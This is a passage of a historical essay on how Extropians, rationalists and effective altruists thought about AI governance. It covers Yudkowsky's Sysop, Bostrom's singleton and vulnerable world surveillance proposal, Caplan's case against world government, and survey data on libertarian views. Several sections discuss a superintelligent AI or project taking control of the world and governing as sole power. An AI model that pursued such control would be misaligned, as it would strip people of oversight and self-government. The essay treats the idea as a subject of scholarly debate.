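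Anders Sandberg's objection in August 2001, which Atkins's reply quotes at length, was closer to the old Extropian case against planning. Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who fails because no ruler can know what everybody wants. He argued that an AI would need to process about as much information as the rest of society combined. As other minds became more complex, it would have to grow too, until either growth stopped or society spent most of its resources watching itself. Sandberg preferred a messy future in which disasters happen and people develop countermeasures.

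Atkins answered that the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most complex single being it protected, and could store what it learned about each new kind of threat. He compared it to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what develops on top of it, and compared its cost to that of electricity or government. He had a fair point that the Sysop could know relatively little, since an AI that only prevents attacks does not have to set prices or plan careers. But it would have to recognise attacks that used methods nobody had seen before, and Atkins assumed that it could simulate anything it met. Sandberg's alternative offered no protection against a disaster that left nobody to respond.

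A list member who posted as "Reason" argued that a libertarian society cannot last unless someone coerces the people who would set up a different one, and that the Sysop was such a coercer in machine form. Atkins replied that the Sysop would not force anyone to do anything, because people could form any kind of society they liked within it. He also declined to call it libertarian.

### Whether the Sysop replaced the state

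On one reading, the Sysop merely moved central power from the state to a machine. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* summarises a blog post by someone who remembers hearing Yudkowsky present the idea to five people at a Foresight event around 2001. The blogger argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, "even on silicon". A recollection some twenty-four years old is weak evidence of what people said at the event, but documents from the time support much of this reading. The Sysop would have had the final say over force, divided up property and enforced rules on people who never agreed to them, and nobody could have voted it out. Nick Bostrom later listed such a machine as one possible form of what he called a singleton, a world with one highest decision-making agency.

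*Creating Friendly AI* also explains why Yudkowsky could accept this and still distrust Congress. He thought humans abuse power because evolution gave them the tendency, and that an AI need not have it, so he took the objections to concentrated power to apply only to power held by humans. More had imagined a market inside an intelligent machine, but Yudkowsky thought economies had to rely on self-interest only because humans are selfish, and that other minds might not need to.

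Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to protect people and otherwise leave them alone, which is roughly what a believer in minimal government wants from a state, so calling it a central planner goes too far. He had not first defended a powerful government and then changed his mind about who should run it. He rejected political control of research because he thought officials were ignorant and corruptible and could not reach everyone. None of these reasons is an objection to having a single enforcer. His later demand that governments halt AI therefore conflicts more with his early view of what governments can do than with any belief that power should be dispersed.

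By August 2001 the institute had removed nearly all mentions of the Sysop from its website and was using the term "Transition Guide" instead. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim for, proposing that it work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and act on that.

### Plans for everyone, a majority or a few

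Yudkowsky returned to policy in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted by August 2006 and published in 2008 in a book on global catastrophes. He sorted plans by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a country's voters or the world's governments. A local strategy needs only enough talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.

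Which kind could work depended on what a single AI could do. If one hostile AI could do only limited damage, and friendly ones could contain it, making most AIs friendly would be enough. In that case, he saw a use for law, which he had not in 2001. Legislation might require researchers to publish their safety plans, or punish those whose AIs caused harm.

But he thought it more likely that AI would improve in sharp jumps, and that the first system past some threshold would decide the future. Someone would then have to get Friendly AI right once, on the first attempt, before anyone built a less careful version. This was technically very hard, but a small group could at least try. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was much easier than changing world politics, though he didn't call the latter impossible. The effort would not be wasted if the sharp jumps never came, whereas a plan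 that assumed slow progress would fail disastrously if they did.

In the worst case, one AI could kill everyone but no friendly AI could stop people from building more. Survival would then require every researcher to behave well forever, and he thought humanity would be doomed. He judged halting a technology practically impossible because it also required everyone to cooperate. He considered slowing one down merely difficult, since that took only a majority.

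This classification depends on what a defector can do after the majority has acted. Yudkowsky wrote that whether a single defector could cause a global catastrophe was a fact of nature, not a human decision. That may be true of what an AI can do once it exists, but whether a defector can get the computers to build it depends partly on policy. A majority that controlled the supply of computers would not need everyone's consent. The chapter did not consider that possibility, which Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2001 because he expected the necessary computing power to end up in somebody's basement.

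## Nick Bostrom's case for global coordination and surveillance, 2002–2019

Nick Bostrom had already asked what a majority of countries could do about those that refused to cooperate. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He thought it misguided to put the chance of such a disaster below 25%. Max More's case for free experiment relied on trial and error, which Bostrom thought futile against such risks because nobody can learn from extinction.

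Bostrom's example was a device that could build almost anything atom by atom. He imagined that one laboratory had just made such a device, that others would soon follow, and that a self-copying machine that destroys the biosphere was much easier to build than any defence against it. In that case, he wanted countries to agree to limit the use of these devices for a time and to monitor them. Countries that refused would face persuasion, then pressure and finally force, even if they had attacked no one. He argued that developing the technology without adequate regulation was itself aggression, since it endangered the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The force should be no greater than necessary, and the attackers might owe compensation to the people of the country they attacked.

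This was twenty-one years before Yudkowsky asked states to be ready to use force against forbidden AI training, but Bostrom was writing about nanotechnology. In the same paper, he wanted superintelligence developed early, despite its dangers, because it could help with other threats. He returned to the question of its timing in 2026. He was also still working among the old circle, presenting a version of the paper to a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001 and thanking Robin Hanson and Brian Atkins for their comments.

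### The singleton

Bostrom took several years to define the singleton, his term for a world with one highest decision-making agency. In November 1998 he admitted to the Extropian list that he was still looking for a really good definition. He also told the list that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that its goal might be to let humans and their successors live as they pleased without coercion. So he could keep what the Extropians valued, although the idea conflicted with their distrust of central power.

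In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that a singleton's governing agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine like Yudkowsky's Sysop. Bostrom would also count a moral code as one if it were detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of the whole world. Such a code could spread by telling people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people do so, and can check who is complying, everyone else has a selfish reason to join.

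All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if everyone held back but each has a reason not to. Arms races are the obvious example. Another is the race to colonise space that Hanson had modelled, in which the colonists burn up resources that all could have shared. Solving such problems does not necessarily require a world state, because humanity would only have to behave roughly like one coherent agent, as the EA Forum's entry on the term explains.

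One of Bostrom's arguments directly challenged spontaneous order. He outlined it in an appendix to *Existential Risks* and developed it in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition could change their population much faster than evolution changes humans. Minds that spent some resources on play or anything else unproductive would fall behind minds that only worked. With nearly perfect property rights, the playful minds would survive but own a shrinking share of the total. Without such rights, they would probably die out, and the remaining minds might not even be conscious. A society could tax the pure workers to protect the others, but it would then lose ground to societies that did not. Bostrom concluded that a single agency above all societies might be the only way to prevent this.

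More had praised markets for selecting better results than any other known system. Bostrom in effect replied that competition can select for things people don't value. He presented the argument as a suggestive narrative rather than a proof, which seems right, since it depends on guesses about minds that nobody had built.

Bostrom thought a singleton could turn out badly. In 2002 his list of existential risks included a misguided world government that ended progress and a repressive one that lasted. In 2005 he wrote that a badly governed country may now lose ground to its rivals or lose its people to emigration, and that its reformers can point to a better example abroad. These protections disappear when there is only one power. He still thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, because human groups had grown from bands into nation states and international bodies. He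 expected surveillance and lie detection to help one form, and thought cryptography might hinder centralised singletons, as the cypherpunks had hoped. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he examined one route at length, in which a project gets far enough ahead in AI to take control of the world.

### Differential technological development

Like Yudkowsky in 2001, Bostrom doubted that anyone could completely ban a technology with large commercial value, at least if it needed no rare materials or big factories. In 2002 he instead proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors should arrive before engineered viruses. The proposal resembles Yudkowsky's "selective support" but adds deliberate slowing.

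The principle makes sense even if every possible invention will eventually arrive, because the order still matters. Bostrom later answered scientists who say that if they don't make a dangerous discovery, somebody else will. He argued that a scientist's work is a waste of money if it has no effect on when the discovery comes, and that otherwise stopping the work will delay it.

Researchers and funders can follow this principle without government help, so a libertarian need not object to it. It is harder to know which technologies to slow. Huemer (2020) argued that technologies with more power to do good usually have more power to do harm as well. With AI, it is uncertain even whether faster progress would raise or lower risk. *Differential technological development*, an early attempt to model the problem, found that faster AI progress could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most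 extreme risks, but that different estimates of a few hard-to-measure quantities would reverse the result.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thought humanity had so far avoided a black one by luck.

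He illustrated this with an alternative history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the alternative history, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the method secret, but he could not have persuaded colleagues to stay quiet without telling them why. If the government closed the physics departments, the physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Nobody could confiscate all the glass and metal, and sooner or later people would start destroying cities.

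The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom meant anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's people, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

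- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible to commit even the crimes that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom called the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

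He then sorted the possible disasters by who would cause them and why:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will bring it about.
- Type 2a, "safe first strike": a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do it. The Cold War would have been like this if whichever side attacked first could have destroyed the other's missiles.
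- Type 2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe.
- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": a technology has a hidden danger, and people who are acting responsibly set it off by accident. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

Bostrom rejected a general halt to technology because he thought permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He did not expect much from changing people's motives either. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, that is nearly 8,000 people worldwide, and he estimated that halving their number might reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, or everyone, and he treated each power of ten in between as about equally likely. The number of attackers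 needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the number of potential attackers, a change of less than a third of a power of ten, would be unlikely to bring it below the number needed.

Bostrom was left with preventive policing and global governance. Policing would deal with individuals who want to destroy a city, and governance with states that have reasons to strike first. A germ that could kill billions if one person released it would require both, since a single country that did not monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. He compared a country that refused to monitor them, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

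### The "freedom tag"

To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI programs interpret the video and sound in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something seems suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both people and AI programs monitor the officers. Bostrom said the Orwellian name was intentional.

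Bostrom wrote that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output if the system cost about $140 per person per year. He observed that cameras, data storage and computing were getting cheaper, but he did not predict that price. Covering the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1% of world output only if output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries.

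Bostrom doubted that governments could wait for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to kill people with it the next, while a reliable system would take many years to build. He also found little encouragement in the record of international cooperation, since the superpowers lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades without getting rid of their weapons.

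One possibility was to build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admitted that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He suggested designing the system so that it could operate only with permission from several independent bodies. He also thought that starting carefully in calm times might prevent a harsher project from being launched in a panic, but he left open how likely these safeguards were to work.

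### What Bostrom endorsed

Bostrom called the hypothesis an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He claimed that it provides a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He said that other reasons might outweigh this one, and he gave no verdict on the overall balance. He suggested starting with much smaller steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of key materials.

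Critics have sometimes missed the distinction between analysing a position and endorsing it. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* sets Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis against the values of liberty and progress. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy complained that the essay attacked Bostrom for positions he had only analysed.

Still, the 2019 paper's emphasis is not neutral. Bostrom chose to say "almost nothing" about the downsides, on the grounds that they were already well known, though he did give them a paragraph. In 2002 he had been less guarded, defending pre-emptive force in his own voice and listing surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing "as vigorously as possible".

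AI plays only a small part in Bostrom's 2019 argument, and it does not support the freedom tag. He mentioned a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type 2a case, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. He thought stronger domestic surveillance was as likely to worsen Type 2a dangers as to reduce them, and saw coordination between powerful actors as the remedy. He also called restricting access to materials a great way to reduce some threats. As long as advanced AI depends on scarce chips, it is more like real nuclear weapons, which require scarce materials, than the easily made ones Bostrom imagined.

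### Caplan and the danger of world government

The best-known counterargument, "The totalitarian threat" by Bryan Caplan, appeared eleven years before the 2019 paper. Caplan was an economist at George Mason University, where Hanson also taught. His chapter was published alongside Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). Caplan had told readers of Econlib (2005) that the editors had asked him to write it.

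Caplan first asked why the worst regimes of the twentieth century ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course, but he did not think they had become unworkable, since both regimes were very secure while they were starving millions of people. They softened when Stalin and Mao died and were succeeded by leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, so Caplan saw succession as the main problem for a totalitarian state.

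Free countries made that problem much worse. Senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off from the world, but then it would stagnate and become too weak to resist its neighbours. A totalitarian world government would avoid this dilemma because its officials would have no better society to look at, and it could stagnate without a rival overtaking it.

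Caplan thought surveillance would make dissent easier to find but would probably not make a regime last longer, because the real threat to it was secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He was more worried about brain scans or genetic tests that could find those sceptics, and about drugs that would keep a dictator alive.

He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a 20% chance, since 25% of anything higher would exceed 5%. Yet he also wrote that world government seemed likely to emerge over a few centuries. The two claims are compatible only if many nominal countries survive under a world government, so the numbers are best read as a rough guide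 to his worries.

Bostrom answered Caplan in correspondence, which Caplan reported in a note. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does, and pointed out that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the others. Caplan replied that world government would arise democratically or not at all, but that a democratic one might still turn totalitarian, leaving no free country outside it. He thought modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to take over. That answer is weaker if AI improves in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky expected.

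The law professor Ilya Somin built on Caplan's case. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, he argued that nobody could escape a world government's bad policies by moving abroad, and that voters would understand even less of what it did than they do of what national governments do. Writing at The Volokh Conspiracy, he put the chance of an established world government becoming totalitarian within a century or two at far below 50%, but still considered the risk serious. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* is more reassuring. It points out that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then suppress outside competition, internal resistance and social change. But a regime that captured an existing world government would already have met some of these conditions.

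James Hughes, the historian of transhumanist politics, thought the fear of government was excessive and had favoured world government since 1978. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, told a meeting of people who studied catastrophes that their community had "a strong libertarian bias". He cited as an example a remark that morning by a speaker named Anders, presumably Sandberg, that the risks of government were "quite severe", and answered that anarchy was risky too.

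### Where the argument can fail

Bostrom's conditional claim is hard to reject because most of it follows from his definitions. If civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves the default condition, it has to leave that condition to survive. Even Caplan accepted that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, but he denied that people can usually tell when they are doomed. He concluded from history that "moderation and inaction are underrated".

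The claim that only mass surveillance would work is easier to dispute. In the forum discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a commenter suggested that very good vaccines or protective equipment would also stop a biological black ball. Bostrom agreed that protective technology helps, but pointed out that it offers no lasting solution where defence is much harder than attack. He argues for total surveillance as a general way to survive any dangerous technology that might be invented. Someone who expects these technologies to be few and recognisable has much less reason to want the surveillance tags, because each technology could be dealt with separately.

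The other doubtful step is the inference that anyone should create such institutions because they would prevent a disaster. By Caplan's guesses, replacing today's many countries with one would raise the risk of lasting totalitarianism by about 25 percentage points. In 2002, the lowest figure Bostrom considered reasonable for the total risk of existential disaster was also 25%. If both men were right and the outcomes were equally bad, a world government that removed every other existential risk would, at that minimum, add about as much risk as it removed. Bostrom thought the true risk might be considerably higher, but no government could remove all of it. The guesses cover different periods, so they can't settle the matter, but neither danger is small enough to ignore.

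A treaty on a single technology would leave the number of countries unchanged, so the risk would stay near 0.1% by Caplan's figures. But he did not expect an agency with a narrow purpose to keep to it. He imagined a global environmental agency that began with one problem, put economic pressure on countries that stayed out, and ended up running much of its members' domestic policy. A libertarian who accepts that some technology could kill everyone therefore disagrees with Bostrom largely about whether an agency strong enough to stop it could be kept to that task.

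## What surveys show about the politics of rationalists and effective altruists, 2009–2026

Many people on the Extropian list would have been receptive to Caplan's fear of world government, since more than half of those polled in 2002 were libertarians or anarchists. LessWrong first surveyed its readers in 2009, and 45% of those who gave a clear political answer were libertarians. The share had fallen to 26% by 2014 and was 28% in 2024. Most of the rationalists who took these surveys therefore did not have to abandon libertarianism when some of them began calling for a halt to AI in 2023. Libertarians were even rarer among effective altruists.

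### Political labels on LessWrong

Volunteers run the LessWrong surveys, and anyone who sees the link can take part. The percentages below are shares of the people who answered the politics question, so some are slightly higher than the published figures.

| Year | People surveyed | Labels | Libertarian | Liberal | Socialist or social democratic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | Four labels, from 138 clear answers | 45% | 38% | 12% | 4% |
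| 2011 | 1,090 | Five, including "socialist" | 33% | 36% | 28% | 3% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | Same five | 31% | 37% | 28% | 3% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | Same five | 27% | 36% | 31% | 4% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | "Social democratic" replaces "socialist" | 26% | 29% | 40% | 5% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | Fourteen, from a subset of 1,515 people | 29%, including "left-libertarian" | 14% ("progressive") | 24% | 3% |
| 2022 | 186 | Nine and "other" | 34% | 27% | 23% | 2% |
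| 2024 | 279 | Eleven | 28% | 36% | 21% | 5% |

Some of the shifts in the table come from changes to the survey's labels. In 2014 the organisers changed "socialist" to "social democratic" but kept the same description. According to *2014 Survey Results*, this moved about eight percentage points from "liberal" to the new label. The libertarian share hardly changed that year, so it is probably a better guide to the trend than the two columns beside it.

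*2012 Survey Results* reports answers to three forms of the politics question. Libertarians were 31% of those who answered the standard version, and 30% when "progressive" replaced "liberal" and "socialist". The third form produced a much wider range of answers. Among people who gave one of the eleven most common answers, 30% chose "libertarian" or "left-libertarian", in nearly equal numbers. The 2016 respondents divided similarly. In a table of donations by political label, *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* counts 190 libertarians and 245 left-libertarians. "Left-libertarian" has several meanings, some of which are opposed to the free-market politics of Max More and Tom Bell.

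The 2009 figure is the least certain because it comes from only 138 people. The wording of the question may also have affected it. One libertarian socialist said they would have chosen "libertarian" rather than "socialist" in the 2011 survey if its examples hadn't made clear that "libertarian" meant the American, pro-capitalist kind.

Other answers suggest that the typical respondent cared more about personal freedom than about free markets. In 2012, 476 people reported their scores on the Political Compass, an online test with two scales that run from −10 to 10. They averaged −5 on the scale from libertarian to authoritarian, well towards the libertarian end, but −2.4 on the economic scale, which is left of centre. In 2014 the average respondent wanted slightly higher taxes and a slightly higher minimum wage, and was fairly favourable to a basic income. Of the 923 Americans who answered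 a question about party registration in 2016, 26 were registered Libertarians and 358 were Democrats.

### Newcomers and early members

The libertarian share could have fallen from 45% to 33% between 2009 and 2011 without anyone changing their mind. At least 924 of the 1,090 people in the second survey had not taken the first. Even if all 62 libertarians from 2009 had answered again, they would have been only about 6% of those who gave their politics in 2011. The number of libertarians rose to 352, but the number of liberals and socialists rose faster.

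A comment on *2011 Survey Results* gives more direct evidence of turnover. The commenter measured the strength of respondents' ties to the community by their time there, their karma (points from other users' votes), and how much they had read of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of founding essays. Respondents with stronger ties were more likely to be libertarian, but almost entirely because of their time in the community. Karma and reading made no significant difference.

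If Yudkowsky's essays had been making readers more or less libertarian, the politics of those who had read the most of them should have differed from other readers'. The commenter guessed that LessWrong had grown out of Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog where Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson wrote, and had probably since added more non-Americans, who are more likely to be socialists.

The Overcoming Bias readers fell from 28% of respondents in 2011 to 14% in 2014 and 8% in 2024. Their shrinking share probably explains only part of the later decline in libertarians. If 45% of them had been libertarians throughout, as in the 2009 survey, and the proportion among everyone else had stayed at its 2011 level, the overall share would have fallen from 33% in 2011 to about 31% in 2014. It actually fell to 26%. Either later newcomers were less libertarian than earlier ones, or some people changed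 their minds. The published totals can't separate these explanations because they don't include data on how individuals' answers changed from year to year.

The LessWrong surveys show that the community's membership changed quickly. The organiser of the 2012 survey estimated that about 500 of its roughly 1,200 respondents had taken the previous year's survey, 400 had already been in the community but had not taken it, and 300 were new. In 2013, only about 40% said they had answered the year before. In 2023, about 65% had never taken an earlier survey.

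### Effective altruists and blog readers

Effective altruists supply much of the staff and money for AI safety, so their politics matter here too. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12% in the centre and 4.5% on the right, while 7% called themselves libertarians. "Libertarian" was a separate choice from the left-right scale, so these figures are not strictly comparable with LessWrong's, but the wording cannot easily explain a gap as large as that between 7% and LessWrong's 28%. An AI safety organisation that recruited mainly among effective altruists would have hired few libertarians in the first place.

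The EA Survey also tracks some individuals, which is much more useful here than comparing totals. Of 292 people who were centre-left in 2022 and answered again in 2024, 84% gave the same answer, as did 85% of the 54 who had been in the centre. Six from these two groups had become libertarians. Many people on the left had moved to the centre-left, and there was no clear sign that leftists were more likely to drop out. Political labels therefore seem fairly stable among effective altruists over two years in which AI policy became a major subject. These figures do not show what happened to those who were libertarians in 2022.

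Effective altruists as a whole moved slightly towards the centre. An earlier EA Survey had put 77% on the left or centre-left. This shift is not what one would expect if a general swing to the left had led them to support AI regulation.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveys readers of his blog Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex, which many rationalists follow. His surveys are much larger than LessWrong's. *ACX Survey Results 2024* had 5,981 respondents, more than twenty times as many as that year's LessWrong survey. But in 2022 Alexander changed the wording of the "neoreactionary" option, which makes the political answers harder to compare across years. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* treats the blog's readers as a reasonable approximation of rationalists, mainly because there are so many of them. A third of respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey considered themselves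 members of the blog's community, and another 38% did so with reservations. But people who read the blog for its posts on medicine or psychology may have no connection with AI safety.

### How many of them worked on AI

The LessWrong surveys have the same problem. In 2011, only 16.5% of respondents chose hostile AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity by 2100, slightly fewer than chose an engineered pandemic. In 2016 the figure was 17%. People with strong ties to the community were more likely to choose AI, and in 2011 the longest-standing members were the most libertarian. The early members who worried about AI may therefore have been more libertarian than the table suggests, but we can't tell from the totals alone.

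By 2024, 15% of respondents worked or studied in AI, up from 4% in 2011. About 24% said they belonged to the AI alignment community, 29% that they partly did, and 47% that they did not. The libertarians in that survey could be concentrated in any of these groups.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the site's front page, which the organiser took as an obvious sign that the survey attracts unusually active members. The 2012 organiser worried instead that the survey was missing people at the centre of the community, after meeting some who had never heard of it. The last two samples in the table are also small. Even with random sampling, chance could shift the libertarian share by about seven percentage points either way in 2022 and five in 2024.

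### Attitudes to regulation

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed technology founders and found that a political label is a poor guide to what somebody thinks about regulation. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, they argued that the wealthy people in one industry can share a distinctive set of political views. They drew their sample from a database of founders whose companies had raised early venture capital, and surveyed the general public and party donors for comparison.

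*Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, a summary by one of the study's authors, reports that more than three-quarters of the founders explicitly rejected libertarian ideology. They were liberal on almost everything, including taxation and redistribution, but extremely conservative about government regulation. An interview with Broockman and Malhotra published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes them as more conservative on regulation than most Republicans.

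The study of founders shows that someone can support higher taxes, refuse to be called a libertarian and still want the government to leave technology companies alone. Founders are richer than most LessWrong users and have more to lose from regulation, so we can't assume that LessWrong users share their views. If many rationalists did, the table understates how many once shared the Extropians' distrust of regulation. For example, a liberal programmer who opposed most technology regulation in 2012 and wanted an AI treaty in 2024 would have changed position on AI but would not appear in any count of former libertarians.

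Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% said it was advancing too quickly. At the start of June, YouGov found that majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) held this view.

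Given these polls, the position of AI safety advocates seems to need less special explanation. Millions of Americans who have never read Hayek or Yudkowsky also want AI to develop more slowly, and a newcomer to the cause could already have held that opinion. However, thinking that AI is moving too fast is a much weaker position than supporting a government-enforced halt. Someone might think so because they worry about job losses or children's use of chatbots, and want companies to address those problems themselves.

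### Conversion, turnover or an exception for AI

If individuals had converted, they would have dropped the libertarian label and become more willing to accept regulation in general. If the change came from turnover, the old libertarians would still oppose AI controls, but people with other politics would now outnumber them. If libertarians had made an exception for AI, they would keep the label and still oppose most other regulation while wanting AI controlled.

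Turnover in membership is the best-supported explanation for the fall in the libertarian share up to 2014. LessWrong grew more than sixfold in two years, the longest-standing members were the most libertarian, and those members' share of the community then halved. Some members may also have changed their views, since the loss of the earliest members accounts for only about two of the seven percentage points by which the libertarian share fell after 2011. The fall came years before the main campaigns to halt AI, so those campaigns can't have caused it.

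Since then there has been little sign of libertarians giving up the label. They were 34% of respondents in *2022 Survey Results* and 28% in 2024, a difference that chance could easily produce in such small samples. This is consistent with libertarians making an exception for AI, but equally consistent with libertarians on LessWrong opposing a halt while other members demanded it. The difference between LessWrong and the effective altruists also favours an explanation based on who joined, because effective altruism has few libertarians but provided so many of the people who work on AI safety.

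To choose between these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people at least twice about both AI regulation and the regulation of something else, such as medicines or nuclear power. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) includes a question that would serve for AI, on whether official regulation goes far enough. The EA Survey already links some people's answers across years. Separating people who do AI safety work from those who only read about it would also help. AE Studio, a technology company, came closer to this in 2024 by running separate surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists, with a total of about 375 respondents.

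A new survey cannot show what a few dozen people on the Extropian list thought about regulation in the 1990s. Several of them, including Yudkowsky, Hanson and More, were among the most influential people in the later argument, but they are too few to noticeably change a survey's percentages. The evidence of whether they changed their minds is in their writing.

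## From free information to secrecy and restricted models, 2001–2026

The writing shows a clear change on secrecy, at least. In 2001 Yudkowsky opposed a ban on AI research partly because it would silence public work, and he published his own design for a Friendly AI online. By 2018 the institute he had co-founded was keeping most of its new results private.

The earlier attitude came partly from computer hackers and their slogan that information wants to be free. The slogan is half of a remark that Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, made at a hackers' conference in 1984. "On the one hand information wants to be expensive, because it's so valuable," Brand said, since the right information in the right place can change your life. On the other hand, he said, it wants to be free, because "the cost of getting it out is getting lower and lower all the time". Brand thought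 these two tendencies were in conflict, but people who quoted only the second half treated his observation about costs as a principle.

The Extropians mostly held to the principle of free information. More's "Open Society" favoured free speech and questioning, and he argued for free experiment on the assumption that people would learn from one another's results.

### When true information does harm

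Bostrom introduced terms for the opposite worry in "Information Hazards" (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. The information might be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or just an idea, such as using nuclear fission to power a bomb. Even drawing attention to a published fact can be dangerous. Bostrom cited a memo by the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri, who wrote that his group noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

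Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, because people infer that a secret must be valuable. This had happened recently on LessWrong, where a user speculated in July 2010 that a future AI might punish people who had foreseen it but not helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it, which made the idea famous. He later called his outburst at the user foolish.

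The argument about sharing AI research became practical in December 2015, when OpenAI started as a nonprofit that promised to share its work. Scott Alexander objected that month in a blog post, "Should AI Be Open?" He argued that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing the methods helps whoever is least careful. In reply to an email that linked to the post, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the result, even if OpenAI did not share the science. OpenAI released the email in 2024 during a dispute with Elon Musk.

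Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development (2017) explained the mechanism more fully. A developer two years ahead of its rivals can spend a year on safety and still finish first. If it publishes everything it learns, its lead may shrink to a few weeks, and then any precaution that takes longer could make it lose the race. Bostrom therefore distinguished several kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety methods and goals was probably good, while sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities could make the race more dangerous. But he expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly beneficial, and he recognised that openness made a monopoly less likely.

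Like differential technological development, secrecy required no government. What researchers gave up was outside criticism, which the Extropians had also valued.

### MIRI's unpublished research

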